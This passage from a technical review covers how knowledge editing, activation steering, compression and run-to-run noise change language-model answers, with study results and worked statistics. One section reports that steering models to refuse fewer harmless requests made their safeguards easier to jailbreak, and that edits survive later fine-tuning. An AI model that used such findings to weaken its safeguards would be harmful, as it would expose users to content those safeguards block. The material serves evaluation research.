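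*KLOD* (2026) replies most directly to Yang and colleagues, because it checks its conclusions in free generation. After the KLOD method made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model reproduced 99.6% of the new answers in a sample of 500. For reworded questions, the figure was 48.0% or 61.6%, depending on how strongly the method favored generalization. Newer methods can therefore insert answers that the model gives without teacher forcing, but many of the edits still fail when the question is reworded. The free-generation check leaves out specificity, so it doesn't show how many other answers broke.

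*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core part of its evaluation. Off-target questions also need to be tested with free generation, because a model may give a correct answer and then add a false one. A test that checks only the first few tokens won't detect that error.

### How damage grows with the number of edits

Users of an edited model will want to correct more than one fact. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied edits one after another and measured general ability on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Most methods preserved general ability for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, models answered every question with an empty string or random characters.

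Later edits can also undo earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high but fell sharply as more edits followed. After 1,000 successive edits, average success in ordinary question answering was only 9.3%. At that point one method, GRACE, had perfect specificity, meaning it left other answers unchanged, but its success rate was about 2%.

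The results from 2026 vary widely between methods. *ManiEdit* (2026) measured how Qwen2.5-7B coped with edits that inserted free text instead of single facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts into the same model. The table compares some of their results with those of KLOD:

| Study | Editing method | Edits | General test | Before | After |
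|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ManiEdit* | RECT | 100 | MMLU | 70.4% | 9.3% |
| Anand | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | MMLU | 62.8% | 27.5% |
| Anand | MEMIT | 1,000 | MMLU | 62.8% | 60.5% |
| *KLOD* | OVERTONE | 3,000 | General ability score | 62.1 | 42.5 |
| *KLOD* | KLOD, favoring generalization | 3,000 | General ability score | 62.1 | 57.7 |

Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so a score of 9.3% suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. ManiEdit's own method stayed stable through 500 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) kept over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits, with the largest decline in recognizing paraphrases. It changes only selected entries in a separate memory for short word sequences, so it needs a model that has such a memory. Large numbers of edits are therefore no longer certain to ruin a model, but a method that is safe on one model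 may damage another. MEMIT did little harm to Qwen in Anand's experiment, yet the same number of edits reduced Mistral 7B to 24.3% on MMLU.

The standard editing scores did not detect these collapses. Three of Anand's five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100% and specificity looked normal. This can happen because the scores compare two candidate answers, and a model can rank one above the other even when it can no longer answer questions.

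### Damage behind an unchanged score

General benchmarks can miss damage too. Anand used a cautious version of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, to make the same 1,000 edits to Qwen. The MMLU score was 62.75% both before and after. Anand's reported scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests that the test had 400 questions. The model probably answered 251 questions correctly each time, but they may not have been the same questions.

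Anand looked for a different kind of damage, in how the model weighs documents against its own memory. The test used 174 facts that no edit had touched and that the original model had answered correctly and confidently. For each fact, the model read a passage that either agreed with its answer or contradicted it. Some contradictory passages presented a genuine update, and others made a false claim. Anand measured the model's preference as

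log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

The further this number is from zero, the more confident the model's decision. A system can act on the confident decisions and leave the others to a person if the confident ones are usually right. After the edits, the error rate among the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no effect. Anand measured the error rate on the model's most confident answers, then on gradually larger sets that included less confident ones, and averaged these rates. The edits raised this average by 0.107 and the random changes by 0.005. Even random changes severe enough to cut MMLU to 37.25% raised it by only 0.088. The edited model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, but no random change made the model's confidence unreliable while leaving its MMLU score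 intact.

The damage also appeared in a more realistic task. Anand gave the model search results that included a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Ordinary searches rarely return so many conflicting documents, so the loss in everyday use would probably be smaller. Still, a company that combines editing with document search should test the two together.

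### Edits that later training removes

A working edit may fail after later fine-tuning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks, such as commonsense reasoning. Their edit flip ratio is the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning, which is the break rate among previously correct items, applied to edits.

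In one case, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 had a success rate of 93.2%, which fell to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA. If each edit either succeeds or fails, fine-tuning must have undone at least 46% of the successful ones. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes the edits fragile, because later training can overwrite those directions without affecting anything the training measures.

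Fine-tuning occasionally made failed edits succeed. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning the whole model raised the success rate from 77.9% to 81.2%. Only the edit flip ratio would show whether fine-tuning also undid some edits that had worked.

A team that fine-tunes an edited model therefore has to retest each edit and repeat those that failed. It also can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a malicious edit. When Cheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-J after 1,000 MEMIT edits, the edits' success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

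## Activation steering: measuring effects on behaviors that were not the target

Unlike a knowledge edit, activation steering targets a general trait, such as concision, in every answer the model gives while the steering is active, so it can change many other behaviors too. Developers also choose the strength of the steering, and the damage depends on that strength.

### How steering works

To find a direction for a behavior, researchers usually write pairs of prompts, one that brings the behavior out and one that suppresses it. They record the activations at one layer of the model for both prompts, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over all the pairs. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behavior. They then steered the model with the formula

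h′ = h + α × n × v

where h is the model's activation at the chosen layer, v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 0.02, the push is 2% as long as a typical activation. A negative α pushes against the behavior.

The same α can be mild in one model and destructive in another. Ong and colleagues looked for the largest α that kept the text natural and free of heavy repetition. Depending on the behavior, the limit was 0.008 to 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.3 to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

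### A curve instead of a number

A test at one strength can't show whether a steering method is itself harmful or the strength was too high. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found severe damage, but they tested only the default strength. They acknowledge that weaker steering might have changed the model's behavior while preserving more of its coherence and accuracy.

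Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, at several strengths wherever a method allowed it. A language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. They compared this score with the average of eleven side effects, including losses of fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability. Side effects generally grew with the target effect. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

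Very weak steering sometimes improved off-target scores. Reversing the steering direction eliminated these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the particular direction and not from disturbing the model in general.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, starts from the loss a developer is willing to accept. Raj steered four models toward and away from seven behaviors, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which makes 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the strength with the largest target effect that kept the loss of accuracy within a limit on three question-answering benchmarks. The lower end of the 95% interval had to stay within the limit, so uncertain results failed too. Raj then retested the chosen strengths on new questions:

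| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Passed the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest limit, the target effect held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from accuracy. Some of these failures may be due to chance. Suppose steering flips 4% of the grades on a 1,500-question test, with as many fixes as breaks. Accuracy doesn't change, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −1 to +1 point, so the steering could easily fail a one-point limit.

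A limit on lost accuracy doesn't limit the number of breaks, either. The intervention in the 1,000-question example would have passed all three limits despite causing 40 breaks.

The three-point limit does not protect abilities outside the chosen benchmarks. At the steering strengths Raj selected under that limit, accuracy on 64 GSM8K problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

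### Comparing two methods at the same target effect

Because a strength of 1 can mean different things in different methods, a fair comparison holds the target effect constant instead. Suppose a team makes a model more concise with two methods, A and B, and puts the same 1,000 questions to it at each strength:

| Strength | A: gain in concision | A: breaks | B: gain in concision | B: breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
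| 1 | 10 points | 12 | 20 points | 20 |
| 2 | 20 points | 25 | 35 points | 65 |
| 3 | 30 points | 40 | 40 points | 150 |

At strength 1, A breaks fewer answers than B but has half the effect. To gain 20 points, the team can use A at strength 2, which breaks 25 answers, or B at strength 1, which breaks 20, so B is better for that gain.

For a gain of 30 points, A breaks 40 answers. The team has no result for B at 30 points, but linear interpolation between B's results at 20 and 35 points gives about 50 breaks, so A is probably better. The team could confirm this by testing B at a strength between 1 and 2. If one method can't reach the desired effect at any strength, the team can compare the two only over the range of effects that both reach. It should also compare the number of answers each method fixes at the same gain.

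*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adjusts several steering methods so that they reach the same average concept score before comparing them. Steering can change both the direction and the length of an activation. In these experiments, the direction determined how strongly the concept came through, while the length had a large effect on whether strongly steered text stayed coherent.

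Researchers can also set a minimum text quality and compare the largest target effect each method achieves while meeting it, but the result depends on the minimum. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a judge rated fluency and relevance from 0 to 100. On a test of steering toward emotions, raising the minimum from 75 to 90 reduced the best effect by 91 and 94 percentage points for two common methods, and by 64 for the study's own method. The best effect of a fourth method, SEA, did not fall, because it was so weak that the text already met the higher minimum.

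### What COAST measures as collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, build a similar constraint into the steering itself. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely the new activation must align with the target direction and keeps its length the same. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it looks for the one with the least collateral damage, defined as

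collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ is a matrix calculated from the model's activations on ordinary text. The matrix puts a higher price on movement along directions in which the activations are usually large. For example, if the average squared activation is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and the two vary independently around zero, moving one unit costs 9 along the first and 1 along the second.

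On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as collateral damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the researchers produced these results by varying the strength of steering, and stronger steering both increases collateral damage and lowers accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the measure can identify the less harmful of two methods with the same target effect.

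Slerp, a simpler method, is a more informative comparison. It also preserves the activation's length, but it turns the activation toward the target by the shortest route and ignores Σ. Averaged over all strengths, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.33 points on each of four models. COAST had the larger target effect on three of the models, and Slerp did on the fourth. COAST had a much larger advantage over ordinary steering, which changes the activation's length: up to 20% in accuracy at the same target effect. Much of that advantage may therefore come from preserving the length rather than from the weighting.

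Like KL divergence, collateral damage needs no answer key, but it can't show which answers broke or which behaviors changed.

### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured the changes in behavior directly. They steered three models toward one behavior at a time and scored the answers for 67 behaviors, including empathy, initiative and the use of analogies. Their procedure had seven steps:

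1. They calculated a direction for each behavior and kept those that reliably changed the intended behavior. This left 52 directions for each of two Gemma 3 models and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.
2. They chose 96 prompts, 16 from each of six situations, such as fixing code, calming an angry customer and handling an ambiguous request. The variety matters because an answer about sorting a list, for example, gives a model little occasion to show empathy.
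3. For each direction, they chose five evenly spaced strengths and generated four answers to each prompt at each strength, or 20 answers per prompt.
4. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and each scored behavior, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. Its slope shows how fast the score changes as the strength increases.
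6. They averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts. Multiplying this average by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in score.
7. They used a t-test to check whether the average slope differed from zero, with a correction (false-discovery control) for testing more than 3,000 pairs of behaviors per model.

The result is a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each scored one.

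For example, suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, and one prompt's average score for initiative rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.2. The slope is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5, and the total change is 0.2 points. If the changes for all 96 prompts average 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.4, then

t = 0.2 / (0.4 / √96) ≈ 4.9

which is far more than chance would usually produce.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, so steering one behavior changed about 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in showing initiative, which came from steering the model to explain its policies more clearly.

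Some of these side effects occur together. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. When steering made a model elaborate more, the model also tended to offer more examples, take more initiative and give fewer short answers. But about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when the researchers removed this pattern.

The scores come from a language model, and there is limited evidence that people would agree with them. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the model's scores. Only four of the 15 behaviors reached the level of agreement that the researchers had required in advance.

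Fitting a straight line can also miss a side effect. In Raj's study, a judge scored open-ended answers for hallucination, or made-up information, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A straight line fitted to these three averages is flat, so the slope would show no effect. Ong and colleagues checked for curved relationships like this one and found the curvature usually slight, but a team that tests only a few behaviors can plot the scores at each strength.

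### Random directions as a control

Pushing activations in any direction might disturb a model, so researchers compare the chosen direction with random ones. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median significant side effect, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered only six cells of the matrix and one random seed, so it can't show whether individual random directions differ as much as Kaya's random perturbations did.

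Raj used three kinds of control, with 20 directions of each kind for every strength tested:

- random directions of the same length as the real one
- directions calculated from the same pairs of examples, after randomly swapping the two sides of some pairs
- random directions strong enough to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real steering did.

The last kind is the strictest control because it matches the disruption as well as the size of the push. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero.

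This shows that the target effect depends on the direction. To find out whether the damage does too, a team also has to run the off-target tests with random directions, as Anand did with random changes to a model's parameters.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide to side effects

Testing every behavior takes a lot of computing. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model. A popular shortcut is to compare the steering direction with the direction for another behavior, such as refusal, using cosine similarity:

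cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The assumption is that steering along one direction won't affect a behavior whose direction is nearly at right angles to it.

One problem with cosine similarity is that it is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of A on B as of B on A. Real side effects often differ. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, so cosine similarity must get at least one of the two effects wrong for those pairs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough.

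Cosine similarity also predicts side effects poorly overall. For behaviors held out of the fit, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best modified version explained 23%. Directions more similar to the refusal direction did not have a more positive effect on refusal. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj found a weak correlation of 0.29 between signed cosine similarity and signed side effects. Using absolute values for both reduced the correlation to 0.04.

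A likely reason is that later layers transform the push before it affects the answer. Ong and colleagues therefore used only unsteered text to estimate how the push would change as it passed through the model and which behaviors the changed activations would resemble. This method correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of cases among its own top 10%, and the difference could be due to chance. High similarity is therefore a useful warning, but behaviors with low similarity still need to be tested.

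### Three kinds of specificity

General benchmarks may miss damage to behaviors closely related to the target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) therefore separates three kinds of specificity and tests them in two cases. One is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The other is steering it to rely on a supplied passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

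| Kind of specificity | Fewer needless refusals | More trust in supplied passages |
|---|---|---|
| General | Knowledge, mathematics and fluency stay the same | Knowledge, mathematics and fluency stay the same |
| Control | The model still refuses harmful requests | The model still answers from memory when there is no passage |
| Robust | The model still refuses when users try to get around its safeguards | Irrelevant or misleading passages don't distract the model |

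For needless refusals, they tested five steering methods on four models. General specificity largely held, but one method cut Qwen-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33%. Control specificity also largely held, with significant declines of 7 to 10 points in four of the 20 combinations of method and model. Robust specificity did not hold, because the safeguards became easier to get around in all 20 combinations. In the second case, general and control specificity again largely held, but the steered models became easier to mislead with irrelevant passages.

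The way Goyal and Daumé built the steering helps explain the difference. They included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples and chose the steering strength that best balanced helpfulness against those refusals, but neither step used jailbreak attempts. They also found that jailbreak attempts produce activations resembling those of harmless requests, so steering the model toward answering harmless requests affects both.

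Side effects can also grow when the prompts are in another language. Yang and colleagues prepared steering on English data and tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma 2 model, 11 of 13 methods reduced the answers' relevance to the instructions more than they had in English. With DiffMean, which adds an average difference between activations, the gain in the target concept stayed at 0.31 points on the two-point scale, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points.

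### What an average effect hides

A target score can improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at an ICML 2025 workshop, examines steering against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate bias scores hid this effect, which counting each kind of output separately before and after steering would reveal.

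An average can also hide prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. Suppose steering for concision shortens 70 of 100 answers by 40 words each and lengthens the other 30 by 20 words each. The average answer becomes 22 words shorter, even though 30% of the answers got longer. This can happen because the steering direction is an average over many pairs of prompts, and for some prompts a different direction would make the answer more concise.

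Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, trace the problem to 2024 work by Tan and colleagues, who found that steering sometimes had the reverse of the intended effect and that spurious biases explained much of how well it worked on individual inputs.

Such reversals can occur even when the average change is highly significant. In the worked example for the cross-effect matrix, the average change was 0.2 points, the standard deviation was 0.4 and the t-value was 4.9. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the prompts moved the opposite way. These figures are realistic, because the smallest effects that Ong and colleagues could detect imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. But some of the reversals would be noise, since each prompt's slope comes from only 20 answers.

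Reversals are easier to confirm for groups of prompts. Ong and colleagues excluded any direction that significantly moved its target behavior the wrong way in one or more of the six situations, so their matrix leaves out some of the least consistent directions. Raj calculated directions for sycophancy from questions about either politics or language technology and tested them on the other subject. Sycophancy moved the intended way in 14 of 16 cases.

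To find reversals on individual prompts, a team has to collect several answers to each prompt with and without steering, as Xu and Wu did when comparing model versions. It can then count how many prompts reliably moved in each direction. If the target behavior has a pass mark, prompts that pass without steering but fail with it are cases where steering broke the behavior it was meant to improve.

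## Flips that appear when nothing was changed

A model's answers can flip between right and wrong from one run to the next without any intervention. Chat models usually generate text partly at random, and even when they don't, tiny differences in the computation can change the output when two words are almost equally likely. The number of flips between two runs of the unchanged model is the noise floor.

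### Flips from sampling alone

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. At higher settings it sometimes chooses another one, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the two runs are independent. A break needs a right answer followed by a wrong one, and a fix needs the reverse, so

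P(break) = p × (1 − p)

P(flip) = 2 × p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.8, an unchanged model breaks the question 16% of the time and flips it 32% of the time. At p = 0.5 the figures are 25% and 50%, and at p = 0.99 they are about 1% and 2%. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong never flips.

Average accuracy alone doesn't determine the noise floor. Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions. If it has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, about 420 answers will flip between right and wrong across two runs, but none will if it always gets the same 700 right.

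In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an unchanged coding agent eight times on 128 programming tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run and 83 in none, so all the flips between runs came from the other 35.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) models this pattern with a beta distribution, in which most questions have success rates near 0 or 1. The expected flip rate between two runs is then accuracy × (1 − accuracy), half of what it would be if every question were equally hard. At 70% accuracy, that is 21%, or 210 flips in 1,000 questions. Wang also compared more than 100,000 pairs of different models, and the same formula roughly predicted how often two models of similar accuracy differed. So on many tests, replacing a model with another of similar accuracy flips about as many answers as the formula predicts for rerunning the original model.

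Even without an intervention, a model that noisy would produce more than twice the 100 flips in the 1,000-question example. Many current models are steadier. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by asking each the same questions five times. Two runs gave the same grade 96.9% of the time through the APIs that software developers use and 94.8% of the time through the ordinary chat websites, equivalent to 31 and 52 flips in 1,000 questions. The least consistent system, GPT 5.4 Thinking on the chat website, changed grade about 9% of the time. Many of the tests were easy for these models, which reduces the noise.

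An intervention can also make a model noisier. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the chat websites' hidden instructions to their API requests, agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%. A noise floor measured on the original model may therefore be too low for the changed one.

Sampling noise alone produces equal numbers of breaks and fixes on average. But if a team reruns only the questions the original model got right, there are no wrong answers to fix, so every flip caused by noise will look like damage.

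### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same question can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. If the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, the model may choose the other one, and everything it writes afterward may change.

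Thinking Machines Lab attributes these flips to changes in the batch, which a user cannot control because it includes other people's requests. It rejects the common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the kernels a model normally uses give exactly the same result whenever they process the same batch.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or type of GPUs can also change answers at temperature zero. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

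Restarting a server can also change its answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites a bug report about vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When vLLM starts, it times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest, so it can pick a different one each time it launches. The answers changed between restarts even with a setting meant to make them independent of the batch.

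Kernels that always add in the same order exist, but they are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the first version from Thinking Machines Lab slowed a model by 61.5%, and that LMSYS's own version caused an average slowdown of 34.35%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown is why people mostly use repeatable computation for debugging.

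When runs are perfectly repeatable, the noise floor is zero and the intervention caused every flip. Some of those flips may still not be meaningful, because two answers were nearly tied and any equally small disturbance would have changed the result. Random changes of the same size, like Kaya's, can show how many flips are of this kind.

### How large the floor was for two compressed models

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured several of these causes separately. It tested two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which choose one option from a fixed list, for example to classify a customer's message. The study counts every changed decision as a flip, so its flip rate is churn.

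Each model made the same 2,400 decisions under each condition. The table gives the number that changed:

| What differed between the two runs | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, uncompressed model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, uncompressed model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Program that runs the model (two comparisons) | 6 and 8 | 16 and 13 |
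| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| Compression to 8 bits (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| Compression to 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| Compression to 4 bits (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

Causes other than compression changed between 0% and 0.92% of decisions, while the 4-bit formats changed between 3.5% and 5.8%. On both models, every 4-bit format changed clearly more decisions than any cause other than compression. The 8-bit formats did so in 29 of 32 comparisons.

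Whether mild compression changes more decisions than the floor depends on which floor is used. Q8_0 changed 21 of Clef-flash's decisions, barely more than a restart of the NVFP4 model did. But Q8_0 ran on llama.cpp, where the uncompressed model repeated every decision exactly, so all 21 changes are excess against that floor. A floor measured on the same program as the compressed model is more relevant than the largest one in the table.

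The researchers registered five predictions before analyzing the compression results, and two were wrong. They had predicted that FP8 would change no more decisions than a restart, and that switching programs would change at least as many decisions as 8-bit compression.

After testing Clef-flash, they also suspected that restarts become noisier as compression gets stronger. But Clef's 8-bit model was steadier across restarts than its uncompressed one. So a noise floor measured on one model or format can't be used for another.

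One repeat may not be enough either. The third start of Clef's NVFP4 version differed from the first on 22 decisions but from the second on only 4. The first start compiled its code from scratch and worked through the full tests, while the later two reused compiled code and ran only the 2,400 decisions. The researchers can't tell which of these differences in setup mattered. They recommend restarting several times and reporting the largest difference between any two starts.

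The study also ran the full tests, with 31,275 questions. Q4_K_M changed 1,000 of Clef's answers: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. Clef therefore got only six fewer questions right, which lowered its accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Some of the 1,000 changes came from the switch to llama.cpp, which changed 156 answers even without compression.

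These floors come from one computer and two closely related models, and most are based on a single restart. Models that write long answers may have much higher floors because a changed token can alter everything after it. The study cites experiments by Patodiya in which agents repeated the same tasks while the server reused earlier computation. Repeated runs diverged in 37.4% of cases for a 16-bit model and 82.5% for a 4-bit one.

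### Running the original model twice

A team can measure its own floor by running the original model twice on the same questions and calculating the flip rate between the two runs. It then runs the changed model on those questions at least once. The excess flip rate is the flip rate between the original and the changed model, minus the floor.

The repeat must include every source of noise that could affect the main comparison. If the changed model ran after a restart on a busy server, a repeat on the same quiet server without a restart will give too low a noise floor. If the intervention was fine-tuning, measuring the variation between training seeds also requires training the model again.

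Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, used this design to test whether models change their answers when the options are relabeled or reordered. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after relabeling. Relabeling broke five answers, fixed five and changed one wrong answer to another, for 11 changes in total. Rerunning the original prompt with no edits changed four answers, so the excess from relabeling was seven changes, or 14 percentage points.

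They averaged this excess over groups of related model versions. For 18 versions asked to run at temperature zero, relabeling changed 6.7 percentage points more answers than a repeat did, with a 95% interval of 4.6 to 8.8. For 13 others run without a stated temperature, the excess was 0.7 points, with an interval that extended down to zero. Without the repeat for comparison, the changes in the second group might have looked like an effect of the new labels.

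To calculate an interval, a team gives each question a score:

d = (1 if the original and changed models differ, otherwise 0) − (1 if the two original runs differ, otherwise 0)

The average of d is the excess flip rate. With N questions, its approximate 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of d divided by √N. The interval is paired because both comparisons use the same questions. The approximation is unreliable when there are only a few flips.

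Suppose that in the 1,000-question example, a second run of the original model flips 20 answers, 10 of which are among the 100 that flipped after the intervention. Then 90 questions score 1, 10 score −1 and the other 900 score 0. The excess is 80 / 1,000, or 8.0 percentage points, with an interval of about 6.1 to 9.9.

On each of the 10 questions that flipped both times, the changed model got the same grade as the second run of the original, and only the first run differed. The intervention probably had little to do with those flips.

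### Why the changed model needs a repeat too

Repeating only the original can hide a real change. Let p be the original model's chance of answering a question correctly and q the changed model's. The chance of a flip between them is

p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

If an intervention raises a question's success rate from 0.8 to 0.9, the result will flip between a run of the original model and a run of the changed one 26% of the time. Two runs of the original would flip 32% of the time, so the excess is −6 points even though the model has changed, because the changed model is more consistent from run to run.

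Running both models twice solves this problem. The average of their noise floors is p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q), and subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

excess = (p − q)²

Over a whole test, the excess is the average squared change in the questions' success rates. It is zero only if no success rate changed, and apart from sampling error it can't be negative. In the example it is 0.01. If the changed model in the 1,000-question example also flips 20 answers when rerun, the average floor stays at 20 flips and the excess stays at 8%.

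### What the excess can't show

An excess of 8% could mean that the intervention erased or added particular answers, with 80 questions going from always right to always wrong or the reverse. It could also mean that the intervention made many answers more or less dependable, with accuracy shifting by 50 percentage points on each of 320 questions, since 0.32 × 0.5² is also 0.08.

The excess also doesn't show which flips the intervention caused. About 20 of the 100 flips in the example would have happened anyway, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 80. Satla and Nagaraj give the same warning about their single repeat.

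Across Clef's restarts, the number of flipped questions stayed almost the same, but some of the questions differed. Compared with the uncompressed original, the first start of the NVFP4 version changed 137 decisions and the second changed 139. The two starts differed from each other on 22. At least 127 decisions must therefore have changed both times, but up to 10 changes from the first start disappeared in the second, and up to 12 new ones appeared. Anyone who investigated every changed decision after one run would have spent part of that time on changes that happened by chance.

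Subtracting noise from the breaks alone doesn't give the number of questions that the intervention damaged. If 10 of the 20 flips in the repeats are breaks, the example has 40 − 10 = 30 excess breaks. But a question whose success rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9 breaks 8% of the time instead of 16%, which lowers this total and can offset damage to other questions.

### Testing the Reliable Change Index

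To find out which questions changed, each model has to answer each question several times. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 by asking both models each of the 2,000 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, then applied the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved or deteriorated. *Reliable Change Index (RCI)* explains that questionnaires are imprecise, so a score has to change by more than a certain amount before the change counts as reliable.

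For each question, Cacioli calculated

index = (new success rate − old success rate) / standard error of the difference

and called the question changed if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the standard error is right, an unchanged question should cross one of these limits only about 5% of the time. The published standard error for the two Llama models is 0.085, so a success rate has to move by at least 0.167. With ten answers, success rates move in steps of 0.1, and a difference of two answers is enough.

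Cacioli then compared these results with a single run of each model at temperature zero. The index classified 425 questions as changed, and the single runs showed no flip on 179 of them (42%). The single runs showed flips on 329 questions, and the index classified 83 of those (25%) as unchanged. Cacioli concludes that single runs both miss real changes and show false ones.

That conclusion depends on whether the index itself can tell a real change from noise. The binomial distribution gives the chance that two sets of ten answers differ by two or more when the success rate hasn't changed:

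| Success rate of both models | Chance of wrongly calling the question changed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 11% |

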